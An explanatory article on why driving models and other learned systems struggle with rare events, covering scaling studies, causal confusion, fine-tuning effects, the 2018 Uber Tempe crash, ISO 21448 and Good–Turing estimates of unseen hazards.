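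The largest of these datasets is Waymo's. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers to train models that predict how the car and other road users will move. As they increased training compute, the loss fell as a power law plus a constant. They found that the best use of compute is to increase the number of training examples in proportion to compute^0.44 and model size in proportion to compute^0.63. They could not tell whether the constant reflects the real unpredictability of traffic or limits of the study, such as the size of the dataset and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models.

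A closed-loop test, in which the model drives in a simulator and faces the results of its own actions, is a better measure of safety, but studies using such tests disagree. NVIDIA's models, tested on simulated highways where they mainly had to keep in lane, stopped improving after 256 hours of data and left the road about once per kilometre. Zheng and colleagues found no power law in closed loop, and their models' safety scores rose quickly at first and then more slowly. In Waymo's simulations, failures kept falling as computing power grew, although the range was too narrow to establish a power law. Waymo also counted a run as failed if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so its failure rate doesn't measure collisions alone.

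In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (June 2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues trained a driving model by imitation on 100 to 80,000 scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Its collision rate in unseen scenes fell from 18.3% to 7.3% as the training set grew to 10,000 scenes, but was still 7.3% at 80,000. The network had only 1.4 million parameters at every data size, which may explain the plateau. But a similarly small model that learned by trial and error in simulation had a collision rate of 2.3% after 10,000 scenes, so the training method probably mattered too.

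Jeon and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read predictions about nearby vehicles from the network's internal values. With more data, the imitation model became better at ignoring distant vehicles. In simulated collisions, however, the vehicle it was about to hit stood out clearly only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash.

### Did anyone measure rare cases separately?

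These studies mostly measured averages or broad categories. Naumann and colleagues separated lane keeping (91.8% of their data) from turns (5.2%) and lane changes (3%). Error fell more slowly for lane changes than for lane keeping, with an exponent of 0.35 against 0.41, and at 8,192 hours it was still 1.54 metres against 0.88. This is what one would expect if less common behaviour takes more data. But lane changes, at 3% of the data, are still 30,000 times as common as a one-in-a-million event.

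Baniodeh and colleagues reported results by type of road user, including pedestrians and cyclists, but not by rare event. They chose their simulated test scenarios to be interesting and diverse, so the fall in failures has some relevance to difficult driving. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) fits a separate scaling law to each cluster of driving scenes, but the clusters it gives as examples, such as highways and busy intersections, are broad.

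Reversing was the rarest category that Jeon and colleagues tracked, at under 1% of the data. The imitation model had no collisions in reversing scenes once it had trained on more than 5,000 scenes in total, but results varied widely between runs because there were so few cases. Its internal predictions for reversing vehicles stayed weak.

None of these studies plotted failures at a named hazard, such as a school bus with its stop arm out, against the total amount of driving data. Zheng and colleagues came closest. They defined 23 scenario types and tested two on which their model did badly, both involving moves between main roads and side roads. But they increased the share of those two types while keeping the total amount of data fixed, so their experiment tested which data to collect rather than how much.

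### Rare facts in language models

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can count how often a fact appears in the training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) did this for trivia questions by counting the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by an average of ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. The count overstates the useful evidence, since only a third of the documents in a sample contained enough information to answer the question.

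People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so rare facts are probably not just harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model from scratch without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, which suggests that the number of documents affects accuracy.

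They doubted that collecting more text would help much, because five large text collections from different sources largely agreed on which facts were common and which were rare. The same may be true of driving, since the same situations would probably be rare for a second fleet in a similar city. They also estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, but that estimate extrapolates from models released in 2022 and is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers are still studying the underlying problem, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys its mechanisms and possible remedies.

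### Learning from a single example

In a long tail, many kinds of situation appear exactly once in the training data. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model must memorise such examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. By Feldman's definition, a model has memorised an example if it gets that example right after training on it but probably would not have otherwise.

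Suppose that one image in a dataset of 50,000 bird images shows a species in an unusual pose. If about one in 50,000 of all bird images shows that pose, it may well appear again, and memorising the image will help the model. If the pose is far rarer, memorising the image is almost useless. One image is not enough to tell which is the case, so a model that ignores all such images also loses the useful ones.

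The theorem puts a price on this:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ depends only on how frequent the different kinds are and on the size of the dataset. Feldman considers a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with β = 1. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind in the dataset. The best possible error is about 15%, and a model that fails to fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

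Feldman's theorem strengthens one part of the Mobileye argument by showing that the loss of accuracy can be large if noise prevents a network from learning single examples. But Feldman also points out that image classifiers typically fit 95% to 100% of their training examples, even when they get only 50% to 80% of new ones right. This weakens another part of the argument, because those networks evidently do learn from single examples despite the noise. They can lose that ability later, since the theorem implies that compressing a model, perhaps so that it runs quickly in a car, can reduce its accuracy most on rare groups.

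The proof relies on a simplified model of data, and it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). Memorising also helps only with kinds of examples that appear in the data at least once. Results in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggest that a model can partly overcome this limit by combining rare examples it has memorised to handle combinations it has never seen.

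### The case for scale

The best argument that more data will be enough also relies on combination. Zheng and colleagues write that models trained on more data gradually learn to "combine known information to achieve generalizable planning for new scenarios". If they are right, learning to handle a rare event depends on how often its parts occur, and those parts may be common. The p in the signal-to-noise formula would then be much larger than the frequency of the whole event, and the billion examples in the table could fall to thousands.

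Based on their closed-loop results, Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo call scale "a key lever to improve performance in both open-loop and closed-loop". They suspect that earlier studies found a gap between the two tests because those studies compared models that differed in many ways at once, whereas Waymo changed only the scale. Waymo can also collect much more data. In autumn 2025, its fleet took less than three weeks to drive 5.6 million miles, the amount used in the study, although the fleet's miles would have no human driver to imitate.

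Plateaus in other studies may also come from the models. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared planners that produce a single path with diffusion planners, which can represent several good paths. With repeated doublings of the training data, the diffusion planners kept improving at a steady rate, while the single-path planners showed diminishing returns. This is encouraging because the noise in the Mobileye argument comes from ambiguity about the right action.

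Combination works less well when a rare detail reverses the usual rule, as when an officer holds back traffic at a green light. More examples of green lights do not teach that exception. In closed-loop tests by Zheng and colleagues, scores for obeying traffic rules rose unsteadily with more data. The researchers attributed this to an imitation model having to infer the rules from what drivers did. They describe data scaling as "assuring safe deployment in the real world", but their results do not support that claim.

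In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that scale has improved much of driving, including some of the tail, but argue that the remaining risk is increasingly concentrated in the tail's rarest part. They examined 151 difficult scenes from the Waymo dataset to see whether a planner's path added a danger that the human driver's path did not. One leading planner, which they had rebuilt themselves, added such a danger in 65% of the scenes, and another did in 51%.

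## Why can fine-tuning on driving data leave rare cases weak?

A model can drive past a stopped school bus even when its training data contains many examples of one, because its performance depends on how it is trained as well as on how much data there is. Fine-tuning gives most of its weight to ordinary driving, can teach the network to respond to the wrong cue, and can damage what the network learned in pretraining.

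### How an average hides a rare mistake

Fine-tuning reduces a network's average loss over all frames, the single moments that make up a recording. If each type of frame k has a share p_k of the data and an average loss L_k, the total is

L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Suppose that 99.9% of frames show steady lane-keeping, with a loss of 0.10, and 0.1% show a rare situation, with a loss ten times as high:

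L = 0.999 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 1.00 = 0.1009

If the network learned to handle the rare situation as well as it keeps its lane, the total would fall to 0.1000, a drop of 0.9%. Making lane-keeping 0.9% more accurate would lower the total by the same amount, so someone watching only the total could not tell which had happened.

The loss also measures errors in a planned path by distance, regardless of how dangerous they are. A path that ends two metres past a stop line can add as much to the loss as one that ends two metres short, although only the first could put the car in crossing traffic.

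A network with enough capacity can still learn a situation with a small share, because it can reduce both terms. The shares matter most when the two goals compete, or when training ends before the small term has come down.

*RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a driving dataset at Qualcomm, hard braking appeared in about 1.5% of frames and pulling away from rest in about 2.8%. Braking for a school bus can only be a small part of that 1.5%.

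Most frames of a stop also show only waiting. At ten frames a second, a 30-second stop behind a bus gives 300 frames. The driver might brake in 30 and pull away in 20. In the other 250, the right action is to keep doing what the car was already doing, so a network can predict it without detecting the bus.

### Learning the wrong cause

Causal confusion occurs when a network learns to act on something that accompanies the driver's action in the recordings rather than on its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks, one given a view of only the road and the other a view that also includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both predict the recorded braking well, but the network that can see the light has learned to brake when it is on. When that network drives, the light comes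 on only after the network has braked, so this rule never makes it start braking.

The researchers tested the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to some networks' input. All the networks predicted the expert's actions in unseen demonstrations almost perfectly, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In Pong, these networks predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the others but played worse.

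de Haan and colleagues also reproduce a comparison by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past path predicted human driving better than one that did not, but covered only about half the distance and had 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4. The margins on the collision figures are wide. Still, the ordinary test on recordings favoured the network that drove worse.

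This problem persists, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two well-known forms of it. In the inertia problem, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, the network learns to repeat its last action. Researchers have fixed individual cases, but nobody has shown that any of these fixes works in another case. Asking an expert for the right action while the network drives works more generally but is expensive. Some researchers blame the car's drift into unfamiliar situations rather than confusion about causes, but the practical danger is the same.

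He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed the camera image from the Impromptu-VLA model. The model still received a text description of the car's state and its movement over the last three seconds. In an open-loop test, the average path error rose only from 0.311 to 0.333 metres, or 7.1%. In a closed-loop simulation of dangerous situations, the safety score fell by 14.6%. This figure may understate the value of the camera, because the model already crashed in 76.6% of the simulated scenarios with the camera on, so its score had little room to fall.

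A model that fails to brake may have missed the obstacle or detected it without acting on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these failures in Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, using pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal values whether the obstacle was there, but 58.1% of the planned paths still ran into it.

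The failure persisted in closed-loop tests. When a car ahead stopped, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the car in 13 of the 24 scenes where it needed to brake. Collisions fell to zero when the researchers used the stopped car's exact position to guide the model as it generated a path, without changing any of the network's values. The model could produce a safe stop, but its detection of the obstacle had too little influence on its plan.

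In real recordings that NVIDIA had flagged as long-tail events, removing the car's movement history changed the planned forward motion about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did.

Causal confusion would produce this pattern, but Cercola and colleagues tested a finished model and did not trace the fault to its training. Their hazards were also all synthetic. Leaving out the speed input may not fix the fault, because a different model without one crashed just as often in the same scenes. They also point out that ordinary tests can miss the fault because human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle at speed, so recordings contain hardly any such moments.

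Causal confusion may explain why some of Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. A network trained on thousands of ordinary stops could learn to go after a short halt at a red octagon, without learning to check whether the bus's stop arm has folded back.

No public evidence shows that this happened in the real incidents. Waymo traced one group of passes to a conflict between two rules, and in the January 2026 pass a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. The inertia problem would have the opposite effect, since it keeps a stopped car stopped. Engineers could test the hypothesis by replaying one stop in simulation and changing only the arm's position, or only the length of the halt, to see which determines when the car leaves.

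### Overwriting what pretraining taught

A pretrained network computes many useful features, such as how strongly part of an image resembles fur or lettering. Its last layer, the head, turns these features into an answer. Full fine-tuning trains every layer, while linear probing trains only the head.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten image datasets with distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning classified 85% of new images of the familiar kind correctly, against 83% for the other method, but 59% of shifted images, against 66%.

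The explanation applies even to a tiny network. Suppose the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has produced the feature x₁ + x₂, which only needs doubling. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing learns to multiply the feature by 2, which gives the right answer for every input.

Full fine-tuning changes the head and the feature at the same time. Because x₂ is always zero, no update affects its part of the feature, while the part for x₁ grows. If the head starts at zero and training takes very small steps, the result is approximately

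1.25 × (1.6x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁ + 1.25x₂

The network now gets every training example right, but its weight on x₂ is 1.25 instead of the correct 2. In a driving model, x₂ might represent whatever distinguishes an animal on the road from the traffic in the fine-tuning data.

The effect depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With weaker features or a small shift, full fine-tuning can do better on both kinds of image. Kumar and colleagues also tried training the head first and then the whole network. This changed the features much less, and accuracy on shifted images was about 10 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

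Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a different repair. They kept a copy of the network from before fine-tuning and averaged its values, θ₀, with the values after fine-tuning, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α = 0.5, each value is halfway between the two. They tested this on CLIP, a model pretrained on web images and captions, after fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a standard image collection. The shifted test sets include sketches, sculptures and photographs that an earlier network had misclassified.

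| CLIP model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged network did better than both originals on both measures, and it takes no more computing power to run. Averaging works here because the second network started from the first. Two networks trained separately from random values usually produce nonsense when averaged.

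Wortsman and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned with two different learning rates differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted images. An engineer who chose between the two rates by ImageNet accuracy could lose robustness without noticing.

These results concern image classification, but researchers have since applied averaging to robots that run vision-language-action models. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports better performance on unfamiliar versions of a task. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) split the change that fine-tuning made into components and learned how much of each to keep. Their merged model performed well at both robot actions and general vision-language tasks.

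### Do driving models forget?

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, measured forgetting in driving models directly. They collected 1,000 images of rare scenes, prompted models to name the noteworthy objects, and compared each driving model's recall (the share of those objects it named) with that of the general model it was built from. Nine driving models kept between about 30% and 74% of the original recall. In one example, a driving model missed kerbs and rocks that the general model had recognised, and planned an unsafe path.

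They also fine-tuned the same small general model in several ways on a varied set of driving scenes.

| Training method | Recall of noteworthy objects | Score on traffic questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 28.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| Their own method | 29.0 | 41.0 |

LoRA trains a small number of added values and leaves the original ones unchanged. It is a common way to limit forgetting, but here it protected recall barely better than full fine-tuning and also lowered the score on traffic questions. Mao and colleagues propose a method that also leaves the original values unchanged. It adds learned prompts and small specialist modules, and chooses among them based on the scene.

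Recall still fell by about a fifth with their method, although the original network was intact, so some of the decline may come from how the models answer. A model that has learned to list only the objects that matter for driving would score lower even if it still recognised the others.

A result from robotics raises the same doubt. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training on robot movements reduced a general model's score on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether objects are present in an image, from 88.87% to 0.04%. A score near zero on such questions suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have recognised some of the objects.

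In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about causes, such as whether a car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than general models built on the same language network. The large range implies that the damage depends on how developers fine-tune the models. But across models, scores on these questions were not statistically related to the accuracy of the planned paths. There is therefore stronger evidence that driving models get worse at answering questions about a scene than that they drive worse as a result.

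Developers can avoid much of the loss of general abilities. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), by the Qwen Team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a model trained on driving data mixed with general images and text. The developers then froze the model and trained only a separate planner on top of it. The model largely kept its general abilities and planned competitively.

The *TwinBrainVLA* researchers also mixed general data with robot data in equal parts, but this did not prevent the loss. The results may differ because they trained the shared network itself to produce actions, while the Qwen-Drive developers had frozen it by that stage. However, *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) notes that a fully frozen network keeps all its pretrained knowledge but performs worse at the new task. In Qwen-Drive, three-dimensional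 perception stayed limited until the developers trained the shared network as well.

### RedLight-VLA

RedLight-VLA, the Qualcomm project that counted hard braking, changes the loss in two ways to improve performance on rare cases. The underlying model predicts the car's path for the next five seconds from half a second of front-camera images, the car's recent movement and its route. Sudhakar and colleagues distinguish rare movements, such as hard braking and pulling away from rest, from events governed by a rule, such as stopping at a red light.

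For rare movements, they give some examples more weight in the average:

1. An algorithm calculates speed and acceleration from the path that the human driver took.
2. It checks for braking, for example deceleration of more than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second, or of more than 3 m/s² at any moment. Similar checks find cars that pull away or speed up.
3. Ordinary examples keep a weight of 1. Rarer movements get more, up to a maximum of 15.
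4. The algorithm divides all the weights by their average, so that the overall size of the loss does not change.

If hard braking made up 1.5% of frames, and those frames had a weight of 15 while all others had a weight of 1, hard braking would account for about 19% of the total weight. With the same weight of 15, a situation that made up 0.1% of frames would account for only about 1.5%.

For rule-governed events, the researchers added three slots to the network's internal sequence and trained it to fill them with the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line, which the path planner can use. Qualcomm's existing perception software supplied the correct values, so nobody had to label images by hand. This trains the network on what a driver is responding to more directly than the recorded path alone does.

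The researchers compared versions of the model in an open-loop test:

| Measure | Original loss | Rule training only | Rule training and reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path crosses the stop line at red when the human did not | 7.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Planned path stops at green when the human drove on | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Speed error at the stop line (m/s) | 0.816 | 0.773 | 0.712 |
| Average path error over 3 seconds near lights and stop lines (m) | 0.274 | 0.255 | 0.247 |

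Together, the two changes cut red-light errors by about one-fifteenth, but false stops at green lights rose by about a fifth. Rule training alone produced the full reduction in red-light errors. Reweighting may have helped with speed at the stop line, but the researchers did not test it alone on the first three measures.

Path error also fell by about 10% in places without a light or stop line, so most of that gain was not specific to traffic rules. In scenes near lights where the human driver was about to slow down, the error over five seconds fell by 12%, from 0.98 to 0.86 metres. That was still well above the model's average of 0.66 metres near lights.

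Sudhakar and colleagues report no margins of error, so the half-point improvement at red lights could partly be chance. They used one dataset and did not test the model in closed-loop driving. Errors in the perception software also pass into the training targets. The rules they tested apply to situations that are not very rare. A relevant traffic light appeared in 38% of frames and a stop line in 10%, whereas a school-bus stop arm would appear in very few.

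The perception software would also have to give stop arms their own label. Reweighting alone would put more weight on the braking and on the last few seconds before the driver pulls away, but not on the long wait in between. Without a label for the arm, the extra weight on departures might make a car more likely to leave too early.

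## How does a foreseen rare event differ from an unforeseen one?

Engineers can label a school bus's stop arm in the training data because they know stop arms exist, but they can't label a hazard that nobody has thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues separate the two cases in a table of hazards at the end of their 2021 paper. A known unknown is a hazard that people have identified but don't fully understand, while an unknown unknown is one that nobody has identified, so its properties are unknown too.

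Whether a rare event is foreseen depends on what a particular person knows, and its status changes once somebody detects the hazard. In the stock-market crash of 1987, for example, US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. A few people had seen the danger, so for them the crash was a known unknown, but for almost everyone else it was an unknown unknown.

Engineers working on a driverless car may know about a hazard that hardly appears in the network's training data. People in the industry use "edge case" both for hazards the engineers didn't foresee and for hazards that are rare in the training data. *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman's 2018 slides for a NASA workshop, called edge cases "the stuff you didn't think of". By 2026, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman preferred to define them as anything under-represented in the training data, however ordinary it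 looks to a person. A stopped school bus can be an edge case only in the second sense, because engineers already know to expect one.

The two senses of "edge case" are easy to confuse. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, described edge cases as "the unknowns" in an article by Tech Brew (2026). That description fits the article's opening example, a disco ball away from a dance floor, but not a school bus. Koopman complains that companies use the term to excuse embarrassing incidents. The excuse is weakest for events that every learner driver studies.

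### Why a school bus is not a black swan

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, popularized the term "black swan" in a 2007 book of that name. He used it for an event that people did not expect because nothing in past experience convincingly pointed to it, that has an extreme impact, and that people explain afterwards as if it had been predictable. The name comes from the black swans that Europeans found in Australia after having seen only white ones.

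A stopped school bus fails the first test because every US state has a law about it and the buses run to a timetable. Koopman notes that school districts publish their stops with estimated times, and that Austin's district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. The stopped bus doesn't fit the second test well either. Passing one illegally can kill a child, but a single pass does not dominate the total harm on the roads the way a single market crash can dominate a decade of stock returns.

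Almost any failure looks obvious in hindsight, as Taleb warns in his third property of black swans. A fairer test of whether an event was foreseen is whether somebody had recorded the hazard beforehand, for example in a law or a company's own training manual. School buses easily pass this test, as do most of the unusual stop signs that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss under "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness".

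### Naming a category and covering it

Developers can foresee that school buses will stop without foreseeing every way a stop can look. Suppose twenty conditions can each take two values, such as day or night, wet or dry, and a child in view or not. Together they give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Recordings of 10,000 stops would cover less than 1% of them.

The figure of a million exaggerates the difficulty if most conditions don't affect one another. If each failure came from just two conditions, such as darkness and rain, engineers would need to check only 760 pairs of values, and eight well-chosen tests can include them all. They would need more tests if failures depended on more conditions at once.

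Some failures depend on a combination of things. In one of Koopman's examples, a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any adequate training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the correct action depends on how the three are related.

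The software fails on other combinations for reasons few people would guess. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Koopman's slides show another detector missing a person standing next to a light pole. An easily foreseen category such as pedestrians can therefore contain unknown unknowns, since engineers would be unlikely to list "next to a light pole" as a danger.

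### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane.

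The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator was supposed to intervene but had been streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

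It also found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its training course for operators included motorised dummies posing as jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The strip between the two carriageways had brick paving that looked like a footpath, along with four signs telling pedestrians not to cross, which suggests the city expected people to try. The staff who trained the operators knew about the hazard, but the software's design did not account for it. The NTSB concluded that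 crossings away from a crosswalk "should be an anticipated safety risk" in city testing.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to consider that any pedestrian might cross the road and to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation does not show which change was responsible, but neither of these two required a new discovery about pedestrians.

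### How ISO 21448 sorts scenarios

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards of this kind, in which nothing is broken but the design or its performance falls short. It complements an older standard for malfunctions. The 2021 draft gives as one example a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification. Uber's omission of jaywalkers was the same type of gap.

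*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that engineers who follow the standard sort scenarios into four areas, based on whether they know about the scenario and whether it makes the system behave hazardously.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the system handles it | Area 2: engineers test it and modify the system |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: no harm, but no evidence either | Area 3: engineers have to discover it |

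The work aims to move scenarios towards area 1. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the steps. Engineers specify the system, identify its hazards and analyse what could cause them. They test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Discovering a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and successfully modifying the system moves the scenario to area 1. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the company can release the system. It then monitors the cars on the road and feeds new problems back into the process.

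A software update can also introduce failures in a foreseen scenario. According to Waymo, its August 2025 update did this with stopped school buses, a known scenario that the company had reason to consider safe. Nobody had foreseen the conflict between two parts of the software.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Counting scenarios is therefore a poor way to measure progress. A company could discover a thousand scenarios in area 3 and barely reduce the danger if each was extremely unlikely.

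*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises industry safety standards for emphasising hazards that somebody has specifically identified. Area 3 of the standard is meant to go further by requiring developers to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not give the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the company must also check after release whether its risk estimate was accurate.

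### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

It is possible to estimate how often unseen types of event will turn up without knowing what they are. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed the method while breaking codes at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Biologists now use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence. The Good–Turing estimate is

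chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all observations

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 odd events, and 1,200 of them are of a type that appears only once. The chance that the next odd event is of a new type is about 1,200/10,000, or 12%.

This works because each event in the collection can be compared with the other 9,999. Exactly 1,200 of the 10,000 events have a type that no other event shares. So 12% of the events would have surprised someone who had seen all the rest, and the next event should be a surprise about as often.

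The result applies to each odd event, so the rate of new types per mile depends on how often odd events occur. If a car meets one every 3,000 miles, roughly the rate at which Waymo found difficult miles in its logs, it will meet a new type about every 25,000 miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would then meet about 80 new types in the first week, and fewer in later weeks as its collection grew.

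With this many observations, chance is a minor source of error. By a bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the true share of unseen types would exceed its average value by two percentage points or more less than 2% of the time. The assumptions are a bigger concern:

- **The events are independent.** When five Waymo cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix on one day, the result was closer to one observation than to five. Counting repeats of this kind separately makes the estimate too low.
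- **The distribution stays the same.** A count from Phoenix in summer does not apply to Boston in winter, or to a city where the fleet has never driven.
- **The types are well defined.** If "animal on the road" is one type, few types will appear only once. If engineers also record the species, the weather and the time of day, almost every event will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%.
- **Somebody records every odd event.** Events that neither the software nor a person noticed are missing from the count.

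How engineers sort events into types matters most, because it brings back the problem of combinations. They should put two events in different types only if the difference could change what the car should do or how well its software handles them, but they often don't know which differences those are.

The estimate also counts a type as seen after one appearance, even though the network may not have learned it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to estimate the combined probability of all situations with fewer than a chosen minimum number of examples, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. Neither number measures how dangerous the missing situations are.

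### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Companies commonly improve a self-driving system by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and driving again. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argued that this "drive/fail/fix" process may never make the cars safe enough if surprises are heavy-tailed, meaning that there are a very large number of rare kinds of surprise, not that their consequences are extreme.

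Koopman's slides compare two imaginary worlds. In both, a car has an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the company tests for a billion miles and fixes everything it finds. The last row of the table adds the Good–Turing estimate for each world.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
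| Kinds found in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | No known kind left | 1.01 million |
| Estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | Close to 0% | About 99% |

In the second world, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful repairs make the car only 1% better. The overall rate of surprises is the same in both worlds, but the company could tell them apart by counting how many kinds of surprise had appeared only once.

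The usual reply is that growing fleets find surprises faster, which is true in calendar time. A fleet driving two million miles a week would take almost 1,000 years to cover 100 billion miles, but a fleet 100 times as large would take about ten. A correction can also reach every car at once, whereas what a human driver learns helps only that driver.

But at one surprise per million miles, the larger fleet has 200 a week instead of two. In Koopman's second world, the company would have to find and fix 50,000 kinds of surprise to halve the rate. If it discovers each kind only through a failure, that means at least 50,000 unsafe surprises. A larger fleet gets through them sooner but doesn't reduce their number. Koopman makes a similar point about current expansion, since more cars in more cities encounter more edge cases. New cities and changing streets also add kinds to the original list.

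A better reply is that companies can discover hazards without a failure, by searching recordings of human driving or studying near misses. Another better reply is that one correction can cover many kinds of hazard if they have something in common, as when Uber made crossing the road a possible goal for every pedestrian. Koopman accepted in 2018 that generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations would help, but doubted that it would be enough.

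Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and his slide describing the real world as heavy-tailed has a question mark in its title. Real surprises also vary in rarity. A company will meet the more frequent kinds first, so its early corrections should bring large gains and later ones progressively smaller gains. The shape of the tail determines how quickly the gains shrink, as in the Zipf calculation in the earlier section on driving data.

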